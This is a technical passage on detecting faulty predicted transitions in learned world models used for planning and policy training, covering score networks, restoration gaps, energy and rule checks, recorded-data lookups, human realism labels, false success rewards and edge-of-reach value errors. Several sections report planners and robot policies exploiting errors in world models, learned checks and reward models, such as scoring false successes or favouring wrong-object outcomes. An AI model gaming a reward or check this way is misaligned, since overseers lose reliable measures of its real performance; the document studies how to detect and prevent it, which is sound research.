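*MEND* explains this by dividing faulty predictions into two types. An *unreachable state* cannot follow from the current state under any action, like (2,0) after (1,0). An *incorrect action outcome* could follow, but not from the action taken. If the model predicted that "right" from (1,0) leads to (0,0), that would be an incorrect action outcome, because only "left" leads there. Bayes' rule gives each type a factor of its own:

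p(s′ | s, a) ∝ p(s′ | s) · p(a | s, s′).

The first factor measures whether s′ is reachable from s, and the second measures whether the action a explains the change. If the errors in inferring the action from s and s′ are Gaussian, the inverse-dynamics residual is proportional to the negative log of the second factor, apart from a constant.

*MEND* estimates the first factor with a *score network*. In statistics, the score is the gradient of the log-probability, which points toward more probable states. Training adds random noise to real next states, and the network learns which direction leads back. The trained network takes the current state and a predicted next state, without the action, and outputs a vector pointing from the prediction toward plausible next states. The suspicion score is the squared length of this vector, rescaled by the usual squared length on correct predictions.

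On the released DINO-WM model, this score separated better predictions from worse ones with an AUROC of 0.80 on Wall and 0.69 on PointMaze. Fitting a single Gaussian to valid states gave 0.65 and 0.63. On Wall, the inverse-dynamics residual had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than guessing, and giving the score network the action as well didn't help. The paper's explanation is that the world model already receives the action, so even its wrong predictions usually fit the action. The labels are only a proxy, though, because any prediction with above-median error is labeled wrong, even if it is physically possible.

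The inverse-dynamics result seems to contradict the round-trip study, which used the same world model on Wall, because the two studies evaluated different kinds of predictions. *MEND* scored ordinary predictions along recorded trajectories, while Tian and colleagues penalized candidates that a planner had optimized. The failing plans on Wall relied on actions that were too large for the motion the model predicted, which an inverse-dynamics model can detect. Detecting an agent that walks through a wall at normal speed requires the reachability score.

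The same network can also show which part of a predicted image is wrong. DINO-WM divides an image into 196 patches, and the arrow has a separate component for each. *MEND* measures the accuracy of the resulting error map with the area under the precision-recall curve. The map scores 0.71 on Wall and 0.87 on PointMaze, compared with 0.5 for random ranking. It only locates errors within an image, so it might show that the agent is in the wrong place at step 17 without showing at which step it first went wrong.

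One could look for the faulty step by comparing the suspicion scores of all the transitions in a plan, but the published accuracy figures don't cover that use. Each score depends on the predicted state just before it, so in principle a fault at step 12 raises the score at step 12, and sound transitions afterwards score normally. In practice, later scores may also be high, because once the grid's agent has passed through the wall, it is in a cell that no recorded episode from S visits, and the network has little data for scoring what follows. The first high score is therefore the one to investigate first.

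### Restoring a plan after adding noise

A *diffusion planner* generates a whole trajectory at once by starting from random noise and removing the noise in stages. Such planners sometimes produce trajectories that pass through walls. Lee, Kim and Choi (2023), in *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis*, proposed an early check for them, called the *restoration gap*:

1. Take the plan τ and add random noise, which gives τ + σε.
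2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise.
3. Measure the distance between the result and the original plan.
4. Repeat with new noise and average the distances.

As a formula, this is

gap(τ) = E‖τ − restore(τ + σε)‖.

The model should restore a plan almost exactly if it resembles the training trajectories, but should change a plan that crosses a wall into something else. In a large simulated maze, plans that crossed walls had larger gaps between the original and restored versions than other plans did, and plans with larger gaps performed worse. Lee and colleagues also prove limits on the rates of false alarms and missed faults. However, the proof assumes that the model's score is larger by a clear margin for infeasible plans than for feasible ones, which is most of what needs to be established. The check also relies on the same diffusion model that generated the plan. If that model has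 wrongly learned that a wall has an opening, it will probably restore a plan that goes through it.

Computing the gap takes many denoising runs, so Lee and colleagues trained a second network, the *gap predictor*, to estimate it. They then used the gradient of this estimate to steer the planner toward plans with small gaps, which raised the average score in the large maze from 123.5 to 135.4. But the planner could exploit errors in the gap predictor too. When they increased the planning budget, performance fell because the guidance produced plans whose predicted gap was misleadingly small. Any learned check that becomes part of the objective can be exploited in this way, so it is safer to keep one check out of the search and use it only for diagnosis.

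The most direct attempt to identify the faulty transition also uses the gap predictor. An *attribution map* estimates how much each transition contributed to the predicted gap. In the published examples, the maps highlight transitions that cross walls or change direction abruptly. In a block-stacking task, they highlight the moment when the robot knocks over the tower. These are only examples, with no count of how often the highlighted transition was the faulty one, and an abrupt turn can be feasible.

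Lee and colleagues reduced the exploitation by penalizing plans with uneven attribution maps, which raised the score in the large maze to 143.9. They reasoned that a large gap usually comes from a sequence of transitions, so an extreme value at a single transition is more likely to be an outlier. The penalty helps planning, but plans generated without it are more useful for finding one faulty step, because a single extreme value would help locate that step.

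### Reliability scores for chunks of video

Some video world models generate several frames at once, so a check may only be able to score the chunk as a whole. In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to score chunks of eight frames. Its inputs are the predicted frames, the robot's actions, the current image and the first image of the episode. Its output, H, is between 0 and 1, and higher values mean less reliable predictions.

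The training targets come from running the world model on recorded actions and comparing its videos with the recorded ones. Three measures compare visual features, depth and motion, and a fourth rates image quality. The target for H is 1 minus the average of the four scores, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The method requires real video only during training.

On 50 chunks that people had labeled, 18 of them as hallucinated, the network had an AUROC of 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 0.99). Image quality alone had an AUROC of 0.31, which is worse than guessing, so the hallucinated chunks in this sample tended to look better than the others.

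HaWMPO uses the score to train a robot's policy inside the world model. It multiplies the reward R of each chunk by a reliability factor,

R̂ = (1 − αH) · R,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.3, the average success rate on three groups of simulated tasks was 63.7%, compared with 60.9% without the check. The check helped on two groups, by 8.0 and 2.6 points, and cost 2.4 points on the third. There, raising α to 1 turned the loss into a gain of 2.2 points. On a real robot, the policy succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, against 29 for the method it builds on.

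Scaling the reward can miss a fault that pays off later. If the fault is in a chunk with no reward, and the reward comes in a later chunk that looks sound, the formula changes nothing. In the grid it even does harm. Treat each step as a chunk, let H be 1 at the faulty second step and 0 elsewhere, and set α to 1. The rewards of −1, −1 and 9 become −1, 0 and 9, so the impossible plan's return rises from 7 to 8. (The increase comes from the negative reward at step 2. If all rewards are 0 or more, scaling them can't raise the return, but a delayed payoff can still escape the penalty.)

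### Combining a check with per-step gains

Applying the reliability factor to the gains avoids this problem, because a gain appears at the step where the plan's prospects improve. The corrected return is

V(s₀) + Σ γᵗ(1 − Hₜ)gₜ.

With real values, the grid plan starts from V(S) = 3 and has gains of 0, 4 and 0. Setting H to 1 at step 2 removes the 4 and leaves 3, the return of the best real route. Only positive gains should shrink, since shrinking a negative one would make the plan look better.

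To choose which transition to investigate, a similar product is useful:

mₜ = qₜ · max(0, γᵗgₜ),

where qₜ is an unreliability score between 0 and 1. The product is high only for a transition that is both doubtful and responsible for much of the predicted return. Suppose a check gives the grid's three transitions the scores below. The third is high because that step starts from an unfamiliar cell.

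| Step | Unreliability q | Gain | Product m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The check alone would pick step 3, which is sound. The product picks step 2.

If q were the probability that a predicted transition is wrong, the product would roughly estimate how much return the plan could lose there. Raw disagreements and residuals are not probabilities, and their sizes change with depth and the model. A practical choice for q is the share of real transitions at a similar depth that have lower scores. This puts different checks on one scale for ranking, but q is still not the probability that the transition is wrong.

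An experiment by Wang and colleagues illustrates why unreliability alone is a poor guide. They added random noise to a model's belief about the feature that determined which of two goals was active. The planner failed in 43 of 240 episodes, and 35 of those failures ended in a hazard. Failure depended on whether the noise flipped the belief at the decision points after a door, which the total prediction error did not reveal.

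*Seeing Through the Illusion* (Ahmed, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues, 2026) tested a related combination of scores for choosing among whole candidates. The method rates each candidate from a world action model by adding three scores: how smooth and valid its actions are, how consistent they are with the actions an inverse-dynamics model infers from the predicted video, and how much progress the last frame shows. On 50 simulated robot episodes, executing a single candidate without selection succeeded 6% of the time. Choosing among four candidates succeeded 16% of the time with consistency alone, 20% with progress alone, and 24% with the full sum.

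The last difference amounts to two episodes. On a larger benchmark, with 2,000 episodes per method, the sum gave 78.3% and progress alone gave 77.4%, a difference of about one standard error. The combination may help, but the evidence is weak. A plan with a faulty transition that raises its predicted return would have high predicted progress and low consistency. Adding the scores lets the high progress make up for the low consistency, while multiplying them limits this effect.

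The product can miss a fault because it is 0 whenever either factor is 0. If an inverse-dynamics check accepts the move through the wall, then q = 0 at step 2, and the product there is 0 despite the gain of 4. If the values come from the faulty model, every gain is 0, so every product is 0 however high q is. When there is time to investigate several transitions, it is worth including the highest ones on each separate list as well as those with the highest product.

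## Recorded data, known rules and human judgement as checks

Gains and learned checks narrow a plan down to one or two suspicious transitions. Existing knowledge may settle whether such a transition is possible before anyone starts a simulator or a robot. There may be a recording of something similar or a rule that always holds in the environment, or a person may see that the prediction is absurd.

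### Looking up similar recorded transitions

Suppose a plan contains a suspicious transition from ŝ to ŝ′ under action a. Recorded data can test it in three steps:

1. Find the k recorded state-action pairs (sᵢ, aᵢ) closest to (ŝ, a). A simple distance is dᵢ² = ‖(ŝ − sᵢ)/σₛ‖² + ‖(a − aᵢ)/σₐ‖², which divides every coordinate by its standard deviation in the data so that the choice of units doesn't matter.
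2. Discard pairs that are too far away. To set the limit, take some real pairs, measure how far each is from the nearest pair in another episode, and use the distance that only 1 in 100 exceeds.
3. For each remaining neighbor, compare the recorded change, sᵢ′ − sᵢ, with the predicted change, ŝ′ − ŝ.

If the neighbors all changed in much the same way and the prediction is clearly different, the prediction is probably wrong. If the neighbors changed in different ways, it is better to look at them one by one than to average them. In the grid, suppose nobody has recorded the action "right" at (1,0). The nearest recorded "right" moves start one cell away, at (0,0), where the agent moved, and at (1,1), where the wall stopped it. Their average is half a cell of movement, which never happens. Neighbors often differ like this near walls and contacts, where a small shift in position changes the outcome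 completely.

If the lookup finds no close neighbors in the recorded data, it can't show whether the transition is faulty. The world model is extrapolating, which is a reason to try another check but doesn't prove a fault. A faulty plan can also stay close to the data. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) warns that optimization can move a plan away from recorded behavior, but does not claim that this happens to every optimized plan.

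The recordings can also be wrong. Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to the released training data, in which the agent moves two units per unit of action in the video frames but only one in the stored positions. Checking the model's predictions against the frames would have exposed its mistake, but the stored positions would have matched it. Fine-tuning on positions read from the frames raised ordinary CEM's success rate from 39% to 85% of the problems.

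### Where data are thin

The largest study of how data coverage relates to errors is by Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They built MMBench2, a dataset of 427 hours of video from 210 simulated control tasks, and trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 of them. They distinguish three kinds of *hallucination*, meaning a prediction that looks plausible but doesn't match reality:

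- *Perceptual*: the model misrepresents the scene before predicting anything. For example, it may reconstruct an unfamiliar maze with the agent in the right place but the walls of a maze from the training data.
- *Action-marginalized*: the predicted future hardly depends on the action.
- *Scene-diverging*: an impossible event occurs during a longer prediction. In the game Pong, the ball may jump back into play after a point.

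A search for one faulty transition is poorly suited to perceptual hallucinations, because the plan starts from a wrong state and every later step may be correct for the imagined maze.

On four tasks, Hansen and Wang mapped where the agent or object had been in the data and where the model's internal error signal was high. The high values were mostly in rarely visited places, especially at the edge of the explored region. More data helped, but it had to come from useful places. On ten new tasks, a planner using the model scored 0.276 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning on 50 episodes of random actions per task made the predicted images far more accurate but lowered the planner's score to 0.228. With 50 episodes collected where the error signal was high, the score rose to 0.325. (Each score averages only three episodes per task.)

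The three error signals need no labels. The first is the distance between a predicted state and the state obtained by decoding it into an image and encoding that image again. The second is how much the prediction still changes in the later stages of its computation, and the third is how much predictions differ when the model starts from different random noise. Hansen and Wang divide each signal by the usual amount of motion in the scene. The rank correlation between each signal and the error of predicted videos was about 0.80 in absolute value. The table shows their AUROCs for two kinds of failure, along with some simpler scores.

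| Score | Model ignores actions | Scene diverges |
|---|---|---|
| Decode and re-encode | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Change during computation | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Spread across random noise | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Amount of motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to nearest training data | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of training frames for the task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

These numbers are weaker evidence about single transitions than they might seem. The number of training frames is the same throughout a task, so the comparison is evidently about which tasks the model handles badly. The amount of motion also performs almost as well as the signals in the last column. That may be because a scene counts as divergent if the prediction is no better than repeating the last frame, and repeating the last frame is hard to beat when little moves.

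Distance to the training data was informative in Hansen and Wang's study but no better than guessing when Tian and colleagues applied it to optimized plans. Hansen and Wang scored ordinary predictions on held-out recordings, where nothing steers a wrong prediction back toward familiar states. Tian and colleagues scored only the last predicted state of each plan, and the planner had chosen the plan because that state resembled a goal image. The predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real frame would be in all but one of the failing plans on Wall and in 95% of those on Cube.

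The grid has the same pattern. The impossible plan ends at the goal, which every successful recorded episode also reaches, so the distance from the plan's final state to the data is 0. The unfamiliar step, "right" from (1,0), is in the middle of the plan. A lookup should therefore use the suspicious state-action pair and compare outcomes, as in the three steps above. This version seems harder for a search to fool, but neither study tested it.

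### Rules that a transition must obey

A known rule can reject a transition without any similar recording. Four kinds are useful for physical tasks:

- **Speed limits.** An object can't move farther in one step than its top speed times the length of the step.
- **Contact and collision.** Solid bodies can't overlap. The rule has to cover the path between two states as well as the states themselves, because a fast object can cross a thin wall in one step without overlapping it in either state.
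- **Conservation laws.** Energy, momentum or the number of objects can't change without a cause.
- **Action preconditions.** Some actions need certain facts to hold first. For example, a robot can't put down a cup it isn't holding.

The move through the missing wall covers one cell, so it obeys the speed limit. A collision rule would reject it only if whoever wrote the rule knew about the wall.

An energy balance can expose a body that speeds up for no reason. A body with mass m, speed v and height h has the energy

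E = ½mv² + mgh,

where g is the strength of gravity, about 10 m/s². Friction can only reduce this energy, and a motor with maximum power P can add at most PΔt during a step of length Δt. The unexplained energy at a step is therefore at least

Eₜ₊₁ − Eₜ − PΔt,

and a clearly positive result means that the transition is impossible.

For example, a 2 kg cart climbs a hill with a 10-watt motor, and each step lasts 0.2 seconds. The motor can add at most 2 joules per step, and the cart's energy E is v² + 20h.

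| State | Speed (m/s) | Height (m) | Energy (J) | Change (J) | Above the motor's limit (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 0 | 16 | | |
| After step 1 | 3 | 0.3 | 15 | −1 | none |
| After step 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 26 | +11 | 9 |
| After step 3 | 3 | 0.8 | 25 | −1 | none |

At step 2 the cart speeds up while climbing and gains 9 joules more than the motor could supply. That is enough to lift it another 0.45 m, which could decide whether it reaches the top in the plan. Step 3 passes even though the cart still has the extra energy, because the balance tests each step from the state before it. If the body has springs or something else pushes it, the formula needs extra terms.

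The check also needs a tolerance, because even a correct simulator may not conserve energy exactly. Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, studied a simulated pendulum whose textbook energy oscillates by about 12% because of the simulator's approximations. A rule requiring constant energy would flag correct transitions there. It is better to base the threshold on the unexplained energy of real transitions.

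Learned models may need a generous threshold too. *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) reports that a neural network can approximate an object's motion while violating conservation of energy. In trajectories from a diffusion model, energy varied 7,500 to 36,000 times as much as in the true ones. With a model like that, a strict rule might flag nearly every step, so ranking the violations by size is more useful.

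Models that predict in an internal space may not provide speeds and heights. Bao searched the internal states of three DreamerV3 models, trained only on pendulum videos, for a quantity that stays constant along each trajectory but differs between trajectories. The search used no information about energy, but the quantity it found correlated with energy at about 0.97 in every model. It stayed nearly constant while the model received real frames and drifted when the model predicted on its own. Pushing the predictions back toward the quantity's starting value reduced image error over 50 steps by about 3%. A sudden change in such a quantity could mark a faulty step, but Bao did not test tasks with actions or contacts. With friction, the search found no comparable quantity.

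A prediction can pass an energy check and still be wrong. For example, a ball that goes through a wall at constant speed conserves its energy. *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models* (2026) describes a model that conserved a learned energy and remained stable over long predictions. It had learned only from attractive gravity, and when the true force became repulsive, its predictions stayed closer to the motion that attractive gravity would produce.

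### Checking a language model's predicted changes

Language models can also serve as world models by describing in words what an action will change, and explicit rules can then be applied directly to the description. In *World Models in Words*, Bourigault (2026) asked seven models that accept images to answer physics questions and write down the initial state, the change and the resulting state in a fixed format. A program then checked the answers against rules such as that gravity points down, that no object is both above and below another, and that acceleration has the same direction as the net force.

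Between 18% and 42% of the correct answers came with a description that failed these checks. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model, had the lowest rate. A correct final answer is therefore weak evidence that the steps before it are right, just as a predicted goal state is weak evidence for a plan.

Bourigault compared the program with human annotators on 400 descriptions. For errors in the predicted change, its precision was 0.81 and its recall 0.75, so about a fifth of its alarms were false and it missed a quarter of the errors. Some of its rules are crude. For example, it identifies directions by keywords and counts both "right" and "upward" as positive, so it would accept a rightward force that causes an upward acceleration. The program can also abstain, which it did on 7.2% of the descriptions, mostly where the problem didn't specify friction or elasticity. Any rule-based check benefits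 from being able to abstain, since a rule whose assumptions may not hold shouldn't count for or against a transition.

Where nobody has written the rules down, a small network can learn them from real transitions. Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, do this for tasks represented as graphs, in which each node has a status such as "pending" or "completed". The language model chooses an action and predicts which statuses will change. A small transition model makes its own prediction, and the method measures their agreement as

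C = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

where A and B are the sets of nodes that each expects to change. If the language model expects nodes 4 and 5 to change and the small model expects only node 4, C is ½. Low agreement makes the language model revise its prediction or its action before anything happens. The formula has a gap, though, because it compares which nodes change and ignores their new statuses. If one model predicts that a node will be completed and the other that it will fail, C is still 1.

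In live tests with GPT-4o-mini on four benchmarks, the check cut the share of wrong predicted statuses from 17.6% to 3.5% and used about 20% more tokens. The success rate was 100% with and without the check, so the wrong predictions had caused no failures there. Song and Cai also report a rise in success from 66.8% to 83.8%, but in tests where a program imitated the language model's behavior. In another live test, which involved following links in a knowledge graph, success rose from 83.3% to 87.2%, although 79.7% of the predicted statuses were still wrong.

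### Handing the fault back for repair

If the world model is a program, a mispredicted transition can show which line of code needs changing. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes TheoryCoder, a system in which GPT-4o writes the world model in Python. TheoryCoder uses this program to plan, then executes the plan in a game. If the plan fails, TheoryCoder compares the predicted and actual transitions and sends the mismatches to GPT-4o, which rewrites the code. Each mismatch comes with the name of the subgoal the agent was pursuing, which helps GPT-4o find the relevant part of the code.

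One test was the puzzle game Baba Is You, where players change the rules by pushing words around. In one level, forming the sentence "rock is flag" turns the rock into a flag. The program had predicted that the rock would stay, and the mismatch report listed a missing flag and an extra rock at the same coordinates. GPT-4o added code for this case. The published fix corrects this transition but mentions that exact sentence, so it wouldn't cover other cases of the same rule, such as "wall is flag".

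Repairs can also be incomplete. In a level where rocks and "goop" destroy each other, GPT-4o first made only the rock disappear. It needed four attempts to get the rule right, and one of them changed something irrelevant. The transition is therefore worth re-running after every repair, along with earlier ones that the program predicted correctly. Over 13 levels of the game, TheoryCoder called GPT-4o seven times, once to write the program and six times to revise it.

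TheoryCoder also uses handwritten action preconditions. In another of its games, an agent can drop an object only if it is carrying one. A precondition can reject a step before it is executed, while comparing transitions requires the real outcome.

### Asking people which transition is realistic

People can often see that a prediction is impossible even if they couldn't perform the task or write down the rule it breaks. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes using such judgments to repair world models. An annotator compares two predicted trajectories and picks the more realistic one.

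The wording of the question can change the answer. In their example, two routes through a maze share a start and a goal. One takes seven steps, and the other takes three by cutting through a wall, like the two plans in the grid. An annotator asked which route is *better* may well choose the shorter one, and training on that answer would reward the exploit. The same person would probably reject that route if asked which is more *realistic*, because it goes through a wall.

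The labels train the world model itself. For a trajectory σ, the model's log-likelihood is the sum over its transitions,

ℓ(σ) = Σ log p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ),

and the predicted probability that a person finds σ more realistic than σ′ is

1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(σ′) − ℓ(σ))).

Training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the answers. Suppose the grid's model gives "right" from (1,0) a 0.9 probability of passing through the wall and a 0.1 probability of staying put. It then predicts that people will choose the blocked move only 10% of the time. If they choose it every time, training shifts probability from passing through the wall to staying put.

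Each answer from an annotator carries little information. Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed around a million labels to learn small puzzle games about as well as, or better than, they did from 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW reduces the number of labels needed by starting from a trained model and asking about transitions where an ensemble of models disagrees. Each question concerns a single transition, so earlier prediction errors don't confuse the annotator.

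The most relevant test used mazes. Each model first learned from 500 recorded transitions and then received 1,600 labels. The table gives the percentage of transitions each model predicted correctly.

| Maze size | Before | Random questions | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

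Both ways of choosing questions helped in the mazes. RENEW's advantage was clearest in the small ones, and the confidence intervals overlap in the two largest. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 labels from random questions made the model worse than before, while RENEW improved it. But on two simple control tasks with continuous motion, random questions did better than RENEW in one of the two settings tested.

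In these experiments, a program with access to the true next state answered every question instead of people, so the results show what perfect annotators could achieve. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction accuracy and did not test whether planners stopped exploiting the repaired models.

Because RENEW relies on ensemble disagreement, its questions may never cover a wall that is missing from every model. None of the models would generate the blocked move for comparison either. It would be sensible to also ask people about the transitions with the largest per-step gains. Finding a fault takes far fewer answers than retraining a model. A handful of people can judge one suspicious transition, and mixing in some real transitions would show how often they reject ones that actually happened.

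### Which check to run first

The cheapest check that could reject the transition should usually come first.

| Check | Cost | What it can reject | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known rules | Almost nothing once someone has written them | Transitions that break a rule | Faults that obey every listed rule |
| Recorded data | A search through the recordings | Outcomes unlike those of close neighbors | Faults far from any data, or errors in the data |
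| Small transition model | Training on real transitions | Nothing for certain, since either model may be wrong | Mistakes that both models make |
| Human judgement | Minutes of attention per transition | Visibly impossible events | Small errors in speed, force or timing |
| Simulator or real execution | Access, time and sometimes danger | Outcomes that don't occur on repeated trials | Rare outcomes, or errors in the simulator |

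A transition that clearly violates a reliable rule can be rejected without running the remaining checks. Passing a check removes only one possible objection, so a transition with a large gain should still go on to the next check. If a simulator can start from any state, though, it makes sense to re-run the suspicious step in the simulator first.

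## When the jump and the fault are at different steps

A transition with a large per-step gain sometimes passes its check, because the reference produces the same next state from the same predicted state. In an environment without randomness, only three things can then explain the gain. Write r̂ for the predicted reward, r for the real one, V for the value function in use and V* for the optimal real values. For any real transition, r + γV*(s′) − V*(s) is at most 0. Subtracting this from the gain gives

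g ≤ (r̂ − r) + γ[V(s′) − V*(s′)] + [V*(s) − V(s)].

If a sound transition has a positive gain, the predicted reward is too high, V is too high at the next state, or V is too low at the current one. V can be too low at the current state because an earlier fault led there and the improvement only appears in V later. It can also be too low because the plan uses a real opportunity that V doesn't account for.

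### Early errors and a late success

Many robot systems have no value function, only a detector that reports success. This is equivalent to setting V to 0 everywhere, so the whole gain falls on the step where the detector reports success. Suppose the predicted position of a gripper drifts over 40 steps until it is around a cup, while the real gripper ends up 2 cm to the side. At step 41 in the plan, the gripper closes and lifts the cup. A simulator set to the predicted position reproduces that step, because the fault is in the 40 steps before it.

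*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in video world models. It uses such a model to train a *vision-language-action model*, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. The world model generates video in chunks, each based on frames it generated earlier, so early mistakes carry over. An image classifier labels the predicted frames as success or failure, so a false grasp in the video can count as a success.

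To fix this, they start some of the imagined runs at a *keyframe*, a recorded moment shortly before the point where the policy usually fails. The world model receives the first frame of the episode and the last four recorded frames before the keyframe, so it doesn't have to generate the long stretch in between. In their illustration, a run imagined from the start ends in a false success, while a run imagined from the keyframe correctly ends in failure.

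On LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks, the full method raised average success from 40.5% to 69.5%. Keyframes contributed only a small part of this gain. On two of the four task groups, success was 82.5% with keyframes and 79.7% without them. Retraining the world model on runs of the improved policy mattered more, since success was 77.5% when the same amount of data came only from the original policy. Before that retraining, success in the world model could keep rising while success on the actual tasks lagged behind.

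Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the early-error explanation more directly in the sequel, *WoVR+*. They had a two-armed robot pack a phone into a box, a task with four stages and about 700 control steps. They then replayed the actions of a recorded run in the world model, once from the beginning and once from the recorded start of the fourth stage. Objects drifted or disappeared in the replay from the beginning, but not in the shorter one. Predictions from the beginning also overestimated completion rates more with each later stage, while predictions from recorded stage starts stayed closer to the real rates.

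The same comparison can separate an early fault from a fault at the jump. The world model restarts from a real state shortly before the jump and receives the plan's remaining actions. If the predicted success disappears, the original run had probably reached a false state by the restart point. If the predicted success remains but the real attempt fails, the fault comes after the restart or lies in the success detector. When no recording comes close to the plan, the robot can execute the plan's actions up to the restart point, and the world model can start from what the camera then shows.

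Restarts also helped to train the phone-packing policy, but those results are weaker evidence about early errors. Success rose from 6 of 20 trials to 15 when training started equally often from each stage, but was 4 of 20 when training started from each stage only as often as complete runs reached it. Both ways of restarting avoided long predictions, so the difference between them came from how much practice each stage received.

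### A reward for a success that never came

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which a physics simulator produced all the transitions, so they could not be at fault. The reward came from a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text as input and judged whether the robot had completed its task. When the task was to fit a nut onto a peg, the reported reward rose during training, but the robot never succeeded.

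Many of the false reports were premature. Gumbsch and colleagues took three demonstrations of a robot moving a can and cut clips from the start of each one to every possible end point. The model correctly classified all the clips that ended in success, but it also classified 26.1% of the unfinished ones as successes. In some cases the robot had only just picked up the object.

The size of the jump from a false report of success depends on when the report occurs. If success gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, a reported success has a gain of 1 − V(s), where V(s) is the real chance of success from the current state. A false report has a gain of 0.8 if that chance is 0.2, but only 0.1 if it is 0.9. Ranking transitions by gain therefore tends to miss false reports shortly before a likely success.

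A world model that predicts rewards can make the same kind of error. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) gives an example in which a language model imitates a text game. After the command "dance", the model replies that the player can't dance here but awards ten points anyway. The points lead the agent to try "sing" next. Checking only the predicted text would miss this error because the mistake is in the reward.

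To test the reward separately, one can keep the predicted state fixed and get a second judgement of what its reward should be. A person can look at the predicted frame, or a simulator can apply its own success criterion. Running the reward model on real recordings with known outcomes also shows how often it reports false successes. *RoboReward* (2026) found simple mistakes this way even in Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics. In one case, the model gave the highest score to a video that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel instead of lying on it.

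Reducing false reports usually means missing some real successes. Gumbsch and colleagues had a second model rewrite the task instruction until the false reports on the can demonstrations fell to zero, but the share of successes that the reward model recognized also fell, from 100% to 68.8%. Policies trained with rewritten instructions still did better, and on a real robot putting a lid on a pot, they matched policies trained with a hand-written success criterion. *VLAW* (2026) uses a simpler method and accepts a success only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8.

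A reward model can also look accurate overall but reward the wrong behavior. *CriticHack* (2026) reports cases where the reward model separated successes from failures and the robot's success rate rose during training, but the robot also handled the wrong object more often. In the kind of training the paper analyzes, the best policy multiplies the frequency of each outcome by exp(R/η), where R is the reward and η a temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. An outcome therefore becomes more common if its reward is high relative to those of the other possible outcomes.

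For example, suppose 20% of attempts succeed and score 0.9, 10% move the wrong object and score 0.7, and 70% move nothing and score 0.1. With η = 0.2, the frequencies become about 80%, 15% and 5%. Successes and wrong-object failures both become more common, so each kind of failure is worth scoring separately before training starts. This check requires only runs of the initial policy, and its prediction was correct in all nine studies in *CriticHack*.

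*SOLE-R1* (2026) compares reported and true success for whole tasks. If reported success is high and true success is low, the policy has exploited the reward. If both are low, the reward was too weak to learn from. With general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, the policy exploited the reward in most failures. The comparison can attribute a failure to the reward only if the videos are real, because a video generated by a world model may itself be inaccurate.

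### Overrated states at the end of a short run

An overrated state is harder to recognize at the end of a plan, because the negative gain that would normally follow only appears when the plan leaves that state. Suppose the world model has every wall in the grid right, but V gives (1,1) a value of 12 instead of 5. The plan "up, right" ends there and has gains of 0 and 7, although both moves are possible in the real grid. Adding another "up", to (1,2) with its correct value of 6, produces a gain of −7 and removes the whole advantage.

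Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a common training method produces such values systematically. In *offline* reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed dataset without collecting new experience. The method trains a world model on the data, starts short imagined runs from recorded states, and uses them to update the values:

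Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action that the policy would take in s′. In their main experiments, the runs last only one or five steps, to keep model errors from building up.

Some states are then reachable only at the last step of a run, whatever the policy does. Sims and colleagues call them *edge-of-reach states*. The update never corrects the values of these states, because that would take one more step, but it uses them to calculate the values of earlier states. If an edge-of-reach state's value is too high by chance, the policy learns to head for that state, and the overestimate spreads to the states before it.

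To separate this from model errors, Sims and colleagues replaced the learned world model with the true dynamics and changed nothing else. The table shows some of the results, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. MOBILE was the best existing method, and RAVL is their own.

| Task and dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
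| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |

MOBILE penalizes uncertainty in the world model, so the penalty is 0 with the true dynamics. The penalty had apparently been hiding the problem, because uncertainty is usually highest far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be. RAVL instead trains several value functions and uses the lowest estimate. The estimates differ most at edge-of-reach states, so using the lowest one reduces the value most there.

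An experiment in a simple environment confirms the cause. The agent moves on a plane, and its next position is always its current position plus its action. Sims and colleagues again used the true dynamics but cut the imagined runs from 30 steps to 10. Performance improved at first, then collapsed as the values grew without limit. The final policy moved the agent toward an arbitrary edge-of-reach state, regardless of the rewards. Inserting the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which affected 0.4% of states during training, solved the problem completely.

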